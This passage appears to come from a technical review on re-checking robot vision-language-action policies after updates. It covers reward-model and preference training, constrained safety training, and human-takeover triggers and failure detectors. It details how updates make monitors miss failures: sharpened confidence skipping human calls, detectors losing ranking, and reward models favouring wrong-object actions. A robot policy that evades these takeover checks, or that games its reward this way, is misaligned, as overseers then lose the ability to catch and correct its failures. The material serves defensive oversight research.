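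It is less clear whether reinforcement learning makes policies more brittle. In *RobustVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that training only for reward overfits a policy to its training environment. But on a real robot, Kong and colleagues found that an existing reinforcement learning method raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success at folding clothes from 75% to 90% in the original setting, and from 55% to 65% under changed lighting. Each figure comes from 20 rollouts. The lighting change lowered the trained policy's success slightly more than the old one's (25 percentage points against 20), but the trained policy still did better.

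*RobustVLA* also derives a worst-case limit on the reward lost to noise. The limit includes the term $\sum_i \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the largest change in the policy at update $i$, so small changes can add up. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve twenty small updates and miss a large total change. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one is safer.

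### Preference training

The most common method of preference training, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_w)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_l)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $a_w$ is the preferred motion in a pair, $a_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two logarithms counts. Training can therefore make both motions less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more, and the lost probability then goes to motions that appear in neither half of the pair. A retest that covers only situations like the training pairs would miss this.

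The result also depends on who or what chooses the preferred motion. The self-driving method in *DriveDPO* (2025) uses a reward model to score candidate motions, then treats the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest as rejected. If a robot developer did this with Robometer in the drawer task, some preferred rollouts would probably open the wrong drawer, because wrong-drawer rollouts score almost as high as successful ones.

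*VL-DPO* (2026), also about driving, replaced human choices with those of a vision-language model. Combined with imitation, the model's choices led to a score of 8.16 on a measure based on human ratings, compared with 8.01 for human choices. The model supplied up to 11 comparisons per scene, while people supplied only three. But the average distance from the reference path was worse with the model's choices, at 2.88 compared with 2.67.

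There is less evidence for robot arms. Kong and colleagues list GRAPE, a version of OpenVLA trained with DPO, at 80.2% on LIBERO, compared with 76.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. LIBERO does not count collisions, so this gain is not evidence of safer motion.

### Training with a limit on unsafe behaviour

Constrained training adds a cost for unsafe events and limits its average. If $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ the expected cost and $b$ the limit, training solves

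$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le b$$

The software subtracts $\lambda J_c$ from the reward. It raises the weight $\lambda$ while the cost $J_c$ is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a mobile robot in simulated homes. The cost covered events such as hitting furniture, knocking over fragile objects and touching a hot stove. The paper compared the result with FLaRe, a reinforcement learning method that optimizes only task reward.

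| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per episode, FLaRe | Cost per episode, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Summed over the three tasks, the cost fell by 83.58% with no loss of success. The policy also behaved more safely than FLaRe when it failed, with an average cost of 2.2 compared with 71.7 in scenes where the task was practically impossible. The cost is much better evidence of safety than a success rate because it counts unsafe events directly.

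Meeting the cost limit still does not show that the robot is safe. The limit is 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 cost points per episode in the object-finding task. A violation usually costs one point for each time step it lasts, whether the robot brushes a door or touches a stove, so the total could fall even as violations became more serious. The limit also applies to the average, so many episodes without violations can offset a few very bad ones. *VLSA* (2025) adds that nothing enforces the limit when the robot runs.

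*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a stricter definition of success, counting an episode only if the robot reaches the goal without any violation. By this definition, SafeVLA scored 59% on a version of the navigation task, with almost the same average cost as in the original test (1.82 against 1.85). If the two tests are comparable, roughly a quarter of all episodes reached the goal but included a violation.

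Safety behaviour learned in training can weaken when a scene's appearance changes. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the simulated homes, SafeVLA's safety cost rose from 1.9 to 3.1 for finding objects and from 0.4 to 1.8 for picking them up, while success fell by only 6.1 and 2.6 points. The training scenes also matter, since the same method had a cost of 5.0 for finding objects when trained in simple one-room scenes without special hazards. A developer who removes hazardous scenes to save training time therefore needs to repeat the safety tests, even if the constraint stays the same. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that SafeVLA's cost is defined only for its own test environment, so these figures cannot replace collision counts elsewhere.

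Tayal and Nambi's alternative trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. Training pursues only the task reward if the robot can, and only safety if it cannot. On a simulated wheeled robot, this method reduced the safety cost from SafeVLA's 14.6 to 6.9 and raised violation-free success from 34% to 54%. Replacing the detailed safety scores with a binary collision signal reduced the cost further, to 2.8, but also reduced success to 31%. So changing only the safety signal can greatly alter both results.

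Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Zhang and colleagues ran one pick-up task on a real two-armed robot and described its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation, but gave no failure counts. *SafeDojo* (2026) warns that learning by trial and error can require unsafe exploration, and instead trains on rollouts generated by a learned model of the environment. That model is one more component for the developer to record and check, because training does not penalize a hazard that the model fails to predict.

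### What a new reward model voids

Replacing a reward model does not affect a deployed policy until someone trains the policy with the new model. But it immediately voids the pre-training check, along with any failure detector or data filter that uses the reward model. Liang and colleagues, for example, also used Robometer to detect failures and select training recordings.

Once the policy has been through training with the new reward, four kinds of earlier evidence become unreliable even if success has risen:

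- **Failure types:** An old count of wrong-object failures no longer applies, because the new reward may favour different mistakes.
- **Refusals and stops:** A robot that correctly holds still makes no progress, so a progress reward scores it like a failed attempt. By the reweighting formula, training on such scenes should make refusals rarer. None of these experiments tested this, so developers should repeat the paired safe and unsafe scenes used after fine-tuning.
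- **Collisions and contact force:** The policy may take different routes or move faster to earn its reward sooner.
- **Monitors:** The failure detector now receives different behaviour, and reinforcement learning can make a policy overconfident.

The reward model used in training should not also score the retest. In the drawer task, Robometer's average score rose during training even as wrong-object failures increased, so its scores would not have revealed the problem. Evaluators should classify outcomes using human judgment or simulator measurements, apply the same categories to the old and new versions, and report each task separately.

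| Outcome to count | What an increase would suggest |
|---|---|
| Task done, nothing else disturbed | Real improvement |
| Task done, but with a collision or another object moved | The reward ignores side effects |
| Right action on the wrong object | The reward does not depend enough on the instruction |
| Hazardous instruction carried out | Training has weakened refusals |
| Correct stop or refusal | Better restraint, if ordinary tasks still succeed |
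| Failure with a drop, spill or hard contact | Faster or rougher motion |
| Failure with little movement | A lost task, especially if success on it is near zero |

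## Rechecking the confidence scores that trigger human takeover

Many proposals for human takeover rely on the policy's own confidence. The robot computes a confidence score as it works and calls a person when the score falls below a threshold. An update can change what the score means while the threshold stays the same.

### How a score becomes a takeover rule

For a policy that outputs tokens, the simplest score is the average probability of the tokens it chose:

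$$c_t = \frac{q_{t,1} + q_{t,2} + \dots + q_{t,D}}{D}$$

Here $q_{t,d}$ is the probability of the token chosen for action dimension $d$ at time $t$, and $D$ is 7 for OpenVLA. The robot hands control to a human when $c_t$ falls below the threshold. Training teaches the network to predict the next action, not whether the task will succeed, so developers have to measure how well the score predicts success.

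A policy may be uncertain only briefly, for example during a grasp. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that averaging uncertainty over a whole rollout hides such moments, so it uses the highest uncertainty from any short window instead. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small network on the sequence of token uncertainties from $\pi_0$-FAST to predict when the robot should ask for help.

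A flow-matching decoder has no token probabilities, but the software can sample several action chunks from the same image and measure how much they differ. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) averages the standard deviation $s_{j,d}$ across samples, over the $h$ actions the robot will carry out and the $D$ directions of movement:

$$U_t = \frac{1}{hD}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{d=1}^{D}s_{j,d}$$

That system examines the image more closely when $U_t$ exceeds a threshold. A robot could call a person by the same rule.

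Sampling several chunks takes time. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, use only the path from noise to motion that the decoder computes anyway. If only one motion is plausible, the ideal path is straight and its speed constant. If several are plausible, the path usually bends. With $v_i$ as the direction at refinement step $i$, their score over the first $p$ steps is

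$$\text{accel}_p = \frac{p\sum_{i=1}^{p-1}\|v_i - v_{i-1}\|}{\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\|v_i\|}$$

Their alarm keeps a running total of how far the score $z_t$ exceeds its normal level $\mu$, with an allowance $k$ for ordinary variation:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - \mu - k)$$

A brief spike soon fades from the total, while a lasting rise pushes it over the threshold.

### A sharper score with the same risk

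Suppose a policy gives one grasp a probability of 0.70 and another 0.30. The takeover threshold is 0.80, so the robot calls a person. An update then sharpens the probabilities as a temperature of 0.5 would, by squaring each one and rescaling them to add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.70^2}{0.70^2 + 0.30^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

The robot chooses the same grasp, which fails as often as before, but it no longer calls for human help. In this two-option case, a new score of 0.80 corresponds to an old score of 0.67, so every attempt that used to score between 0.67 and 0.80 now goes ahead without help. Raising the threshold to 0.94 would restore the old rule.

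AUROC would not reveal this change, because sharpening leaves the attempts in the same order. The policy's success rate without takeovers would not reveal it either.

In practice, training rarely sharpens every decision equally. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose chess moves. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread probability over the moves, fell from 1.370 to 0.705, but stayed higher on hard puzzles than on easy ones. When sharpening is uneven, no single new threshold can reproduce the old rule for triggering human takeover.

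### Calibration in token-based policies

A score is calibrated if attempts with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this for four token-based policies, with 500 simulated episodes per LIBERO suite. They mostly used the confidence before the first movement. They sorted the episodes by confidence into 12 equal groups and computed the expected calibration error:

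$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{success}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of episodes in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. An error of 0.10 means that confidence differs from the success rate by ten percentage points on average.

Calibration error depended heavily on the task, and for OpenVLA it ranged from 0.060 on the Object suite to 0.381 on Long. It also depended on the architecture. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. NORA had both its highest success rate (96.0%) and its largest calibration error (0.210) on Object. Because it failed so rarely there, most of that error must come from underconfidence, so a fixed threshold could trigger human takeover unnecessarily.

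In tests with OpenVLA, the error fell sharply until about halfway through an episode, then levelled off or rose again. Late in a failed attempt, the policy can assign high confidence to its next movement even though it can no longer complete the task. The error also differed by up to a factor of two between action dimensions, and no dimension was consistently the worst.

Zollo and Zemel gave an example of a confidence threshold that changes as the robot progresses through a task. Their rule would stop the robot when it was near an object and its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over, but in another it would have interrupted a successful grasp. If developers recompute this threshold after an update, about 10% of scores will always fall below it, even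 if the new version fails twice as often.

The paper also tests two ways to reduce the error. Prompt ensembling computes the confidence for 20 rewordings of the instruction and averages the results, while the robot still acts on the original wording. This lowered OpenVLA's error from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal, but it slightly raised MolmoAct's on Spatial. The other method, a form of Platt scaling, rescales each action dimension separately:

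$$\tilde{c}_t = \frac{\sigma(\alpha_1 q_{t,1} + \beta_1) + \dots + \sigma(\alpha_D q_{t,D} + \beta_D)}{D}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the DPO formula, and $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ are fitted to labelled episodes for each dimension $d$. With 100 labelled episodes, rescaling each dimension separately gave a lower error than using one rescaling for all dimensions, by almost 20% in some cases. Neither method changes the robot's actions. After an update, developers have to fit the rescaling again, because the old values of $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ were fitted to the old policy's probabilities.

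The same experiments include a direct comparison before and after compression. Each cell gives OpenVLA's success rate, then its calibration error.

| Suite | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8%, 0.088 | 84.4%, 0.070 | 82.2%, 0.067 |
| Object | 88.0%, 0.060 | 87.6%, 0.057 | 85.0%, 0.091 |
| Goal | 75.8%, 0.151 | 76.0%, 0.140 | 71.2%, 0.161 |

Eight-bit weights did not visibly worsen calibration. Four-bit weights raised calibration error by half on the Object tasks but lowered it on the Spatial tasks, so the effect on one set of tasks does not predict the effect on another.

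### Overconfidence after reinforcement learning

No published study appears to compare takeover scores on the same VLA policy before and after reinforcement learning, but research on language models gives reason to expect problems. Rewarding only correct answers does not discourage overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition maths. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.210 after unconstrained training of a smaller model and 0.125 with a constraint.

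Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause overconfidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found that their models were already overconfident before fine-tuning. The smallest model's calibration error on common-sense questions was 0.30 before fine-tuning, 0.24 after reinforcement learning and 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute most of the drop after reinforcement learning to better answers, since confidence stayed close to 1. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that training for reasoning can improve how models express confidence. It also notes that rescaling recovers only part of the calibration lost in later training.

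A robot's success depends on hundreds of movements, not one answer, so these results justify a test but do not predict its outcome.

The closest experiment on a VLA policy, *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026), used a different kind of training. Godwin fine-tuned OpenVLA to give higher probabilities to its actions in successful rollouts than in failed ones. On 100 test configurations, the AUROC of the same confidence score rose from 0.45 to 0.73, while average success fell from 58% to 55%. An update can therefore make a useless score moderately useful with little change in success, and another update could plausibly make a useful score useless. Godwin did not test calibration or an alarm threshold.

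### When samples become alike or the sampler changes

A trigger based on the spread of sampled motions fires only if the samples differ. A perfectly trained one-step decoder always produces the average motion, so the spread is zero and the trigger never fires, even if that motion hits a vase. Reinforcement learning can also make samples more alike. A software change can make them identical if the inference engine reuses the same noise for every sample, as one engine did between calls in the quantization tests.

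The spread of a policy's sampled actions can be a poor guide to failure even before an update. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, checked whether several scores were higher on tasks with lower success. For the entropy of sampled action chunks, the rank correlation was 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29 for three policies. The negative value means the third policy's samples tended to vary more on tasks where it did better, perhaps because those tasks allowed several good motions.

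An alternative is to train a second copy of the policy and measure how much the two copies disagree about the direction from noise to motion. With this score, the correlations rose to 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44. The second copy needs the same update as the first, because otherwise the score would partly measure the effect of the update.

Rao and colleagues' score tracks the spread of sampled actions without requiring extra samples. Its rank correlation with that spread ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across 12 model-benchmark combinations. They set the alarm for a 10% false-alarm rate, and it caught 85% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures on LIBERO, 49% on the RoboCasa kitchen benchmark, and 94% on a real two-armed robot.

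The score misses mistakes that the policy makes confidently. In one rollout, the robot turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one, and the score stayed low. If reinforcement learning rewards a mistake, such as opening the wrong drawer, the policy may learn to make it confidently too.

Some updates remove a score altogether:

- **A new decoder:** A policy that switches from tokens to direct values, as OpenVLA-OFT did, no longer has token probabilities.
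- **A single refinement step:** Rao and colleagues' score compares successive steps, so it needs at least two. Their published procedure starts the score at zero and updates it from the second step. With one step it would return zero, which is also the value for perfect certainty.
- **A longer execution horizon:** A score called STAC compares each new chunk with the unused part of the previous one. It caught 90% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures on LIBERO but 6% on RoboCasa, where the robot carried out whole chunks and left nothing to compare.

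Rao and colleagues' confidence score is still available when a policy goes from ten refinement steps to five. In their tests with 4 to 20 steps, the score's best correlation with spread stayed between about 0.76 and 0.79. But the score's value depends on the step schedule, so the threshold for human takeover needs to be set again.

### VLAConf and help from an expert

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a flow-matching policy's chance of success by using the policy's internal features to measure how familiar the current situation is from successful demonstrations. The method labels each moment in those demonstrations with a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict the labels. If a situation occurs $n$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $n$ lists, and the expected square of each entry is $1/n$, so a large output means the situation is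 unfamiliar. Platt scaling, fitted on labelled successes and failures, turns that output into a probability of success.

They compared the result with simpler scores for $\pi_{0.5}$, halfway through LIBERO episodes:

| Score | Calibration error | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| The average success rate, for every rollout | 0.017 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 0.056 | 0.731 |
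| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.876 |

The constant score has the smallest calibration error, but it is the same for failures and successes, so a low calibration error alone is not evidence that a takeover trigger works.

The team also tested whether the score could identify which rollouts needed help. In 300 rollouts on LIBERO-Goal, an expert policy took over for up to four action chunks when the score was low. Success rose from 88.7% without help to 94.7% when the expert stepped in on 10% of rollouts. When the expert helped on a randomly chosen 9% of rollouts, success was 89.7%. More help lowered success to 92.0% when the expert stepped in on 30% of rollouts and 92.3% when it stepped in on all of them.

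This evidence is promising, but the test was easier than real use. The team used scores from complete earlier runs to choose which rollouts to help, and a robot would not have those scores in advance. The helper was also another policy, so the test did not include human delay or fatigue. On a real arm, Huang and colleagues measured only calibration. Over 151 rollouts, they found calibration errors from 0.05 to 0.16, depending on the task.

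The VLAConf team kept the policy frozen throughout its experiments. Fine-tuning the policy would change the features that VLAConf uses, so developers would need to retrain its small network and refit the scaling. The team refitted the scaling for each altered version of LIBERO, even though the policy had not changed.

### Comparing the old and new triggers

Once a person takes over, nobody learns whether the robot would have failed, so the comparison should begin in simulation or on a real robot with harmless stand-in objects. During these runs, the system logs when the trigger would have fired but does not hand over control. Both versions of the policy start from the same states and use the old threshold. The counts below are invented and assume 500 rollouts of each version.

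| Count | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 90 |
| Rollouts with a takeover call | 120 | 45 |
| Failures with a call | 80 | 35 |
| Missed failures | 20 | 55 |
| Unneeded calls | 40 | 10 |

The takeover trigger now misses 61% of failures, up from 20%, even though the success rate has risen from 80% to 82% and the takeover rate has fallen from 24% to 9%.

Developers should also check whether each alarm came early enough for a person to prevent harm, and count only those that did as successful warnings. Rao and colleagues' alarms came 17 to 34 chunks before failed simulated episodes ended, but those episodes ran until a time limit. In one, the robot dropped a pitcher several chunks before the alarm.

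A reliability curve plots the success rate against the stated confidence, with one point per group of rollouts. Comparing the curves for the two policy versions shows whether a score of 0.80 still corresponds to the same success rate. Detecting a small shift takes many rollouts. With 500 rollouts in 12 groups, each point is based on about 42 rollouts, so a measured success rate of 80% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

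Calibration error can be misleading here because an improvement in the policy alone can lower it. If a score is always 0.95, its calibration error drops from 0.15 to 0.05 when the success rate rises from 80% to 90%, although the score is as uninformative as before.

Operator workload limits how far developers can move the threshold. If each robot in the example attempts 30 tasks an hour and each call takes two minutes, the old version needs about 14 minutes of operator time per hour, so one operator could just about cover four robots. The new version needs about five minutes, but missed failures rise from 1.2 to 3.3 an hour. A stricter threshold would catch more of these failures but also trigger more calls. Developers should therefore repeat the count at several thresholds and in realistic shifts, where two robots may call at once.

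If AUROC has not fallen, a new threshold or a refitted scaling may be enough. If it has fallen, rescaling the overall score will not restore it, because rescaling keeps the attempts in the same order. The robot then needs a different score or a trained failure detector.

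## Recalibrating or retraining the failure detector

A trained failure detector can catch mistakes that a policy makes with full confidence. But developers fit the detector to rollouts of one policy version, so after an update, like a confidence score, it can have a misplaced threshold or stop ranking failures above successes.

### How SAFE produces a score

The detector in *SAFE* takes as input the activations of the policy's final layer, just before the policy turns them into actions. When its developers plotted these activations for $\pi_0$-FAST, failed rollouts of different tasks drifted into the same region, which suggested that one detector could serve many tasks. They trained a small network $g$ on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. In one version, the network converts the activations $e_i$ from each call of the policy into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is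 the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_i))$$

Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, this version averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks in its training data and 0.78 on new tasks. For OpenVLA, it reached 0.73 on both, while scores based on token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54. Each test used the same policy that had produced the detector's training rollouts, so the results are good evidence of how the detector performs on new tasks but don't show how it performs after the policy's weights change.

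The running total also depends on the execution horizon, the number of actions executed per model call. If developers halve it, the total includes twice as many terms in the same time. A successful rollout's total could then cross the old threshold even though the model's weights haven't changed.

### Setting a conformal threshold

A conformal threshold comes from the scores of past successes. The simplest version has four steps:

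1. Collect $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector.
2. Note the highest score in each rollout.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
4. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, use the score at position $k$ as the threshold.

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If a new successful rollout resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ places among theirs. The chance that it lands above position $k$ is at most $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is never more than $\alpha$.

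A 5% target requires at least 19 successes. With 19, the position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score in the set. With only 18, the formula gives 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds. For a target of $\alpha$, the number of successes $n$ must be at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 9 for 10% and 99 for 1%.

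Even with enough successes, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A detector calibrated on 19 successes has a true false-alarm rate above 10% whenever all 19 scores fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution of success scores, which happens with probability $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. So roughly one in seven developers who follow the procedure correctly will get at least twice the false-alarm rate they asked for.

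SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the rollout. At each moment, it equals the average score of past successes at that moment plus a margin. Lee and Har (2026) preferred a constant threshold in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, because a change of conditions can alter the robot's speed, and two rollouts may then be at different stages of the task after ten seconds. An update that makes the robot faster or slower would cause the same mismatch.

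Both versions assume exchangeability, which means that if the new successes and the calibration successes were shuffled together, no one could tell which were which. A policy update breaks this assumption because the new policy produces different activations and often different motions, so its successes may score higher or lower than the old ones. The theory then puts no limit on the false-alarm rate, which could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

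### Threshold faults and ranking faults

When only the threshold is wrong, failures still score higher than successes, so a new threshold can restore the detector, as it did for the sharpened confidence score.

Setting a new threshold cannot fix a detector whose scores no longer rank failures above successes, and it can hide the problem. Suppose that after an update, failures and successes have the same score distribution. A developer can still collect new successes and set a threshold that meets a 5% false-alarm target, but the detector will then raise an alarm in only 5% of failures. The conformal procedure would not reveal this because it uses no failures.

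Lee and Har's results include examples of both faults. They calibrated several detectors for $\pi_{0.5}$ on 50 successes per LIBERO suite and kept the thresholds fixed while they changed the scenes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When objects in the Object suite changed appearance, a score based on the spread of sampled motions had an AUROC of 0.848 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.537. A better threshold must have existed. If AUROC is $A$, some threshold reaches a balanced accuracy $b$ of at least

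$$b \ge 1-\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{2}}$$

which is 0.72 here. That AUROC rests on only about 32 failures in 500 rollouts, so it is a rough figure, but it is far from chance.

Another detector measured how far the policy's activations lay from those of past successes. In the same kind of scene change on the Long suite, its AUROC was 0.362, so it usually gave successes higher failure scores than failures. Unfamiliar activations are weak evidence of failure, because policies often cope with unfamiliar scenes. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and instructions, and 751 of 1,400 rollouts still succeeded. After fine-tuning, all of a policy's activations may look unfamiliar to this type of detector.

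Those experiments changed the scene but kept the same policy, whereas *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a change of policy. SAFE detectors trained separately for $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ reached balanced accuracies of 0.82 and 0.89. A detector trained on $\pi_0$ and used on $\pi_{0.5}$ for the same ten tasks reached only 0.50. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a detector fits the exact position of one policy's activations, which would be a ranking fault. The balanced accuracy alone doesn't establish a ranking fault, because a detector also gets 0.50 when all its scores fall on one side of the threshold.

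Some detectors cannot be attached to a new policy. SAFE's network takes a fixed number of activations as input, so it could not run when Yang and colleagues moved from $\pi_{0.5}$ to ACT, a policy with a different architecture and a different number of activations. Adding a network to convert one size to the other made the detector partly usable again, but that network also needs fitting and testing. A size mismatch is at least obvious, whereas a detector whose input size matches the new policy runs without an error even if its scores are meaningless.

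A detector that depends less on the position of the activations may still work after an update. Yang and colleagues built one that measures, over a sliding window, how varied the actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions relate to changes in what the robot observes. It scored 0.90 when moved from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_{0.5}$. They also fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ twice, once on expert demonstrations and once with clumsy ones added. A detector trained on the expert-only policy scored 0.716 on the mixed-data policy, compared with 0.728 for a detector trained directly on the mixed-data policy. This is the most encouraging evidence that a detector can still work after fine-tuning. The method still fits a compression step to each policy's rollouts, but that step needs no failure labels.

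### Learning from each outcome after a switch

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector can recover by learning from the outcome of each run. They used 434 recorded real-world runs of four VLA policies on the SO-101, a small, low-cost robot arm. They fitted each detector on ten runs of one task and set its threshold on five more. Later in the sequence, the runs switched without warning to another task, performed by a separately fine-tuned checkpoint.

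Their method keeps most of the detector fixed and refits only its last layer, which has 130 weights. After each rollout it chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\sum_{k}\frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c \in k}\left(y_k-\theta^{\top}z_c\right)^2 + a\,\|\theta-\bar{\theta}\|^2$$

plus a small stabilizing term. Here $y_k$ is 1 if rollout $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, $z_c$ is the input to the last layer at call $c$, and $n_k$ is the number of calls, so long rollouts don't count more than short ones. The factor $\rho$ slowly discounts old rollouts, where $e$ is the number of the latest one. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values $\bar{\theta}$, which matters most while there are few outcomes to learn from.

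The table gives AUROC after the switch, comparing only rollouts of the same task. The full reset refitted the detector on runs of the new task and was given the exact time of the switch.

| Policy | Frozen detector | Full reset at the switch | Continued learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| $\pi_0$ | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
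| Average | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

The gain over the frozen detector was 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.077 to 0.162. The gain over the full reset was smaller, and the team planned that comparison only after seeing the main results. Even at the best average, a randomly chosen failure scores below a randomly chosen success about one time in three.

The improvement also took time. In the first ten runs after a switch, continued learning and the frozen detector both scored 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, continued learning had risen to 0.71 and the frozen detector had slipped to 0.51. A robot that relied on this method after an update would have almost no useful warning during its first ten or so runs, when new failures are least understood. An automatic test for changed inputs did little to help. It triggered a reset for only one of the four policies, and the average score was 0.543. Developers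 know when they release an update, so the release should start the detector check.

The threshold follows a separate rule, which changes it only after successful rollouts. With a 10% target, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when one success in ten raises an alarm. After $N$ successes, the false-alarm rate up to that point differs from 10% by at most

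$$\frac{21}{N}$$

This bound holds even while the detector is still learning. It allows an error of 21 percentage points after 100 successes and 2.1 points after 1,000. Because it applies to the whole history, it can hide a bad period. If a detector had 80 false alarms in 1,000 successes and then 20 in the 50 successes after an update, its overall rate would still be 9.5%.

This rule has to exclude failed rollouts. When Jadhav and colleagues changed the threshold after every simulated rollout, correct alarms raised it as well as false ones. The share of failures caught fell from 94.1% to 29.4%. False alarms also fell, from 8.2% to 0.5%, so the change would have looked like an improvement to a developer who checked only false alarms.

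These results support continued learning but do not isolate the effect of a policy update, because the task and the weights changed together at every switch and either could have caused the low scores. For $\pi_0$, the frozen detector ranked failures equally badly before and after the switch, so continued learning improved a detector that was already weak before the update. Before any switch, continued learning lowered the average AUROC to 0.56, from 0.62 for the frozen detector. In simulation, it gave no clear benefit for a SmolVLA the team fine-tuned themselves.

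The team also reported no false-alarm rate for the real runs. Five calibration runs are too few for a 10% target, so the team aimed for 50%. All the runs were recordings, and no alarm stopped an arm. On a working robot, stopping the arm would prevent anyone from seeing how the run would have ended, and the method needs that outcome to learn.

### How often calibration meets its target

Ordinary conformal calibration sets no target for catching failures. Learn-then-Test, a more demanding statistical method, can set targets for both catching failures and limiting false alarms. For each candidate threshold, it calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the threshold failed to meet at least one target. It accepts the threshold only if those results would be very unlikely, and if no threshold passes, it returns none.

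Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, compared this method with two conformal ones. They trained 14 detectors on simulated rollouts of the policy GR00T N1.7 and calibrated each on 158 to 209 labelled rollouts, more than half of them failures. They required Learn-then-Test to meet both targets with 90% confidence. The table shows how often the measured false-alarm rate met its target, first on tasks used in calibration and then on unseen tasks. The figures for Learn-then-Test cover only the detectors for which it found a threshold.

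| False-alarm target | Learn-then-Test: thresholds found | Learn-then-Test: target met | Constant conformal threshold: target met | Time-varying conformal threshold: target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | 57%, 50% | 71%, 36% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 100%, 71% | 57%, 21% | 79%, 21% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 100%, 86% | 57%, 0% | 71%, 7% |
| 40% | 10 of 14 | 100%, 60% | 64%, 0% | 64%, 0% |

The conformal results on seen tasks are consistent with the theory. With a 10% target, the constant threshold gave an average false-alarm rate of 9.3%, which is within the guarantee, although some individual detectors were above 10% and others below. The guarantee did not apply to unseen tasks, where a 40% target gave an average rate of 70%.

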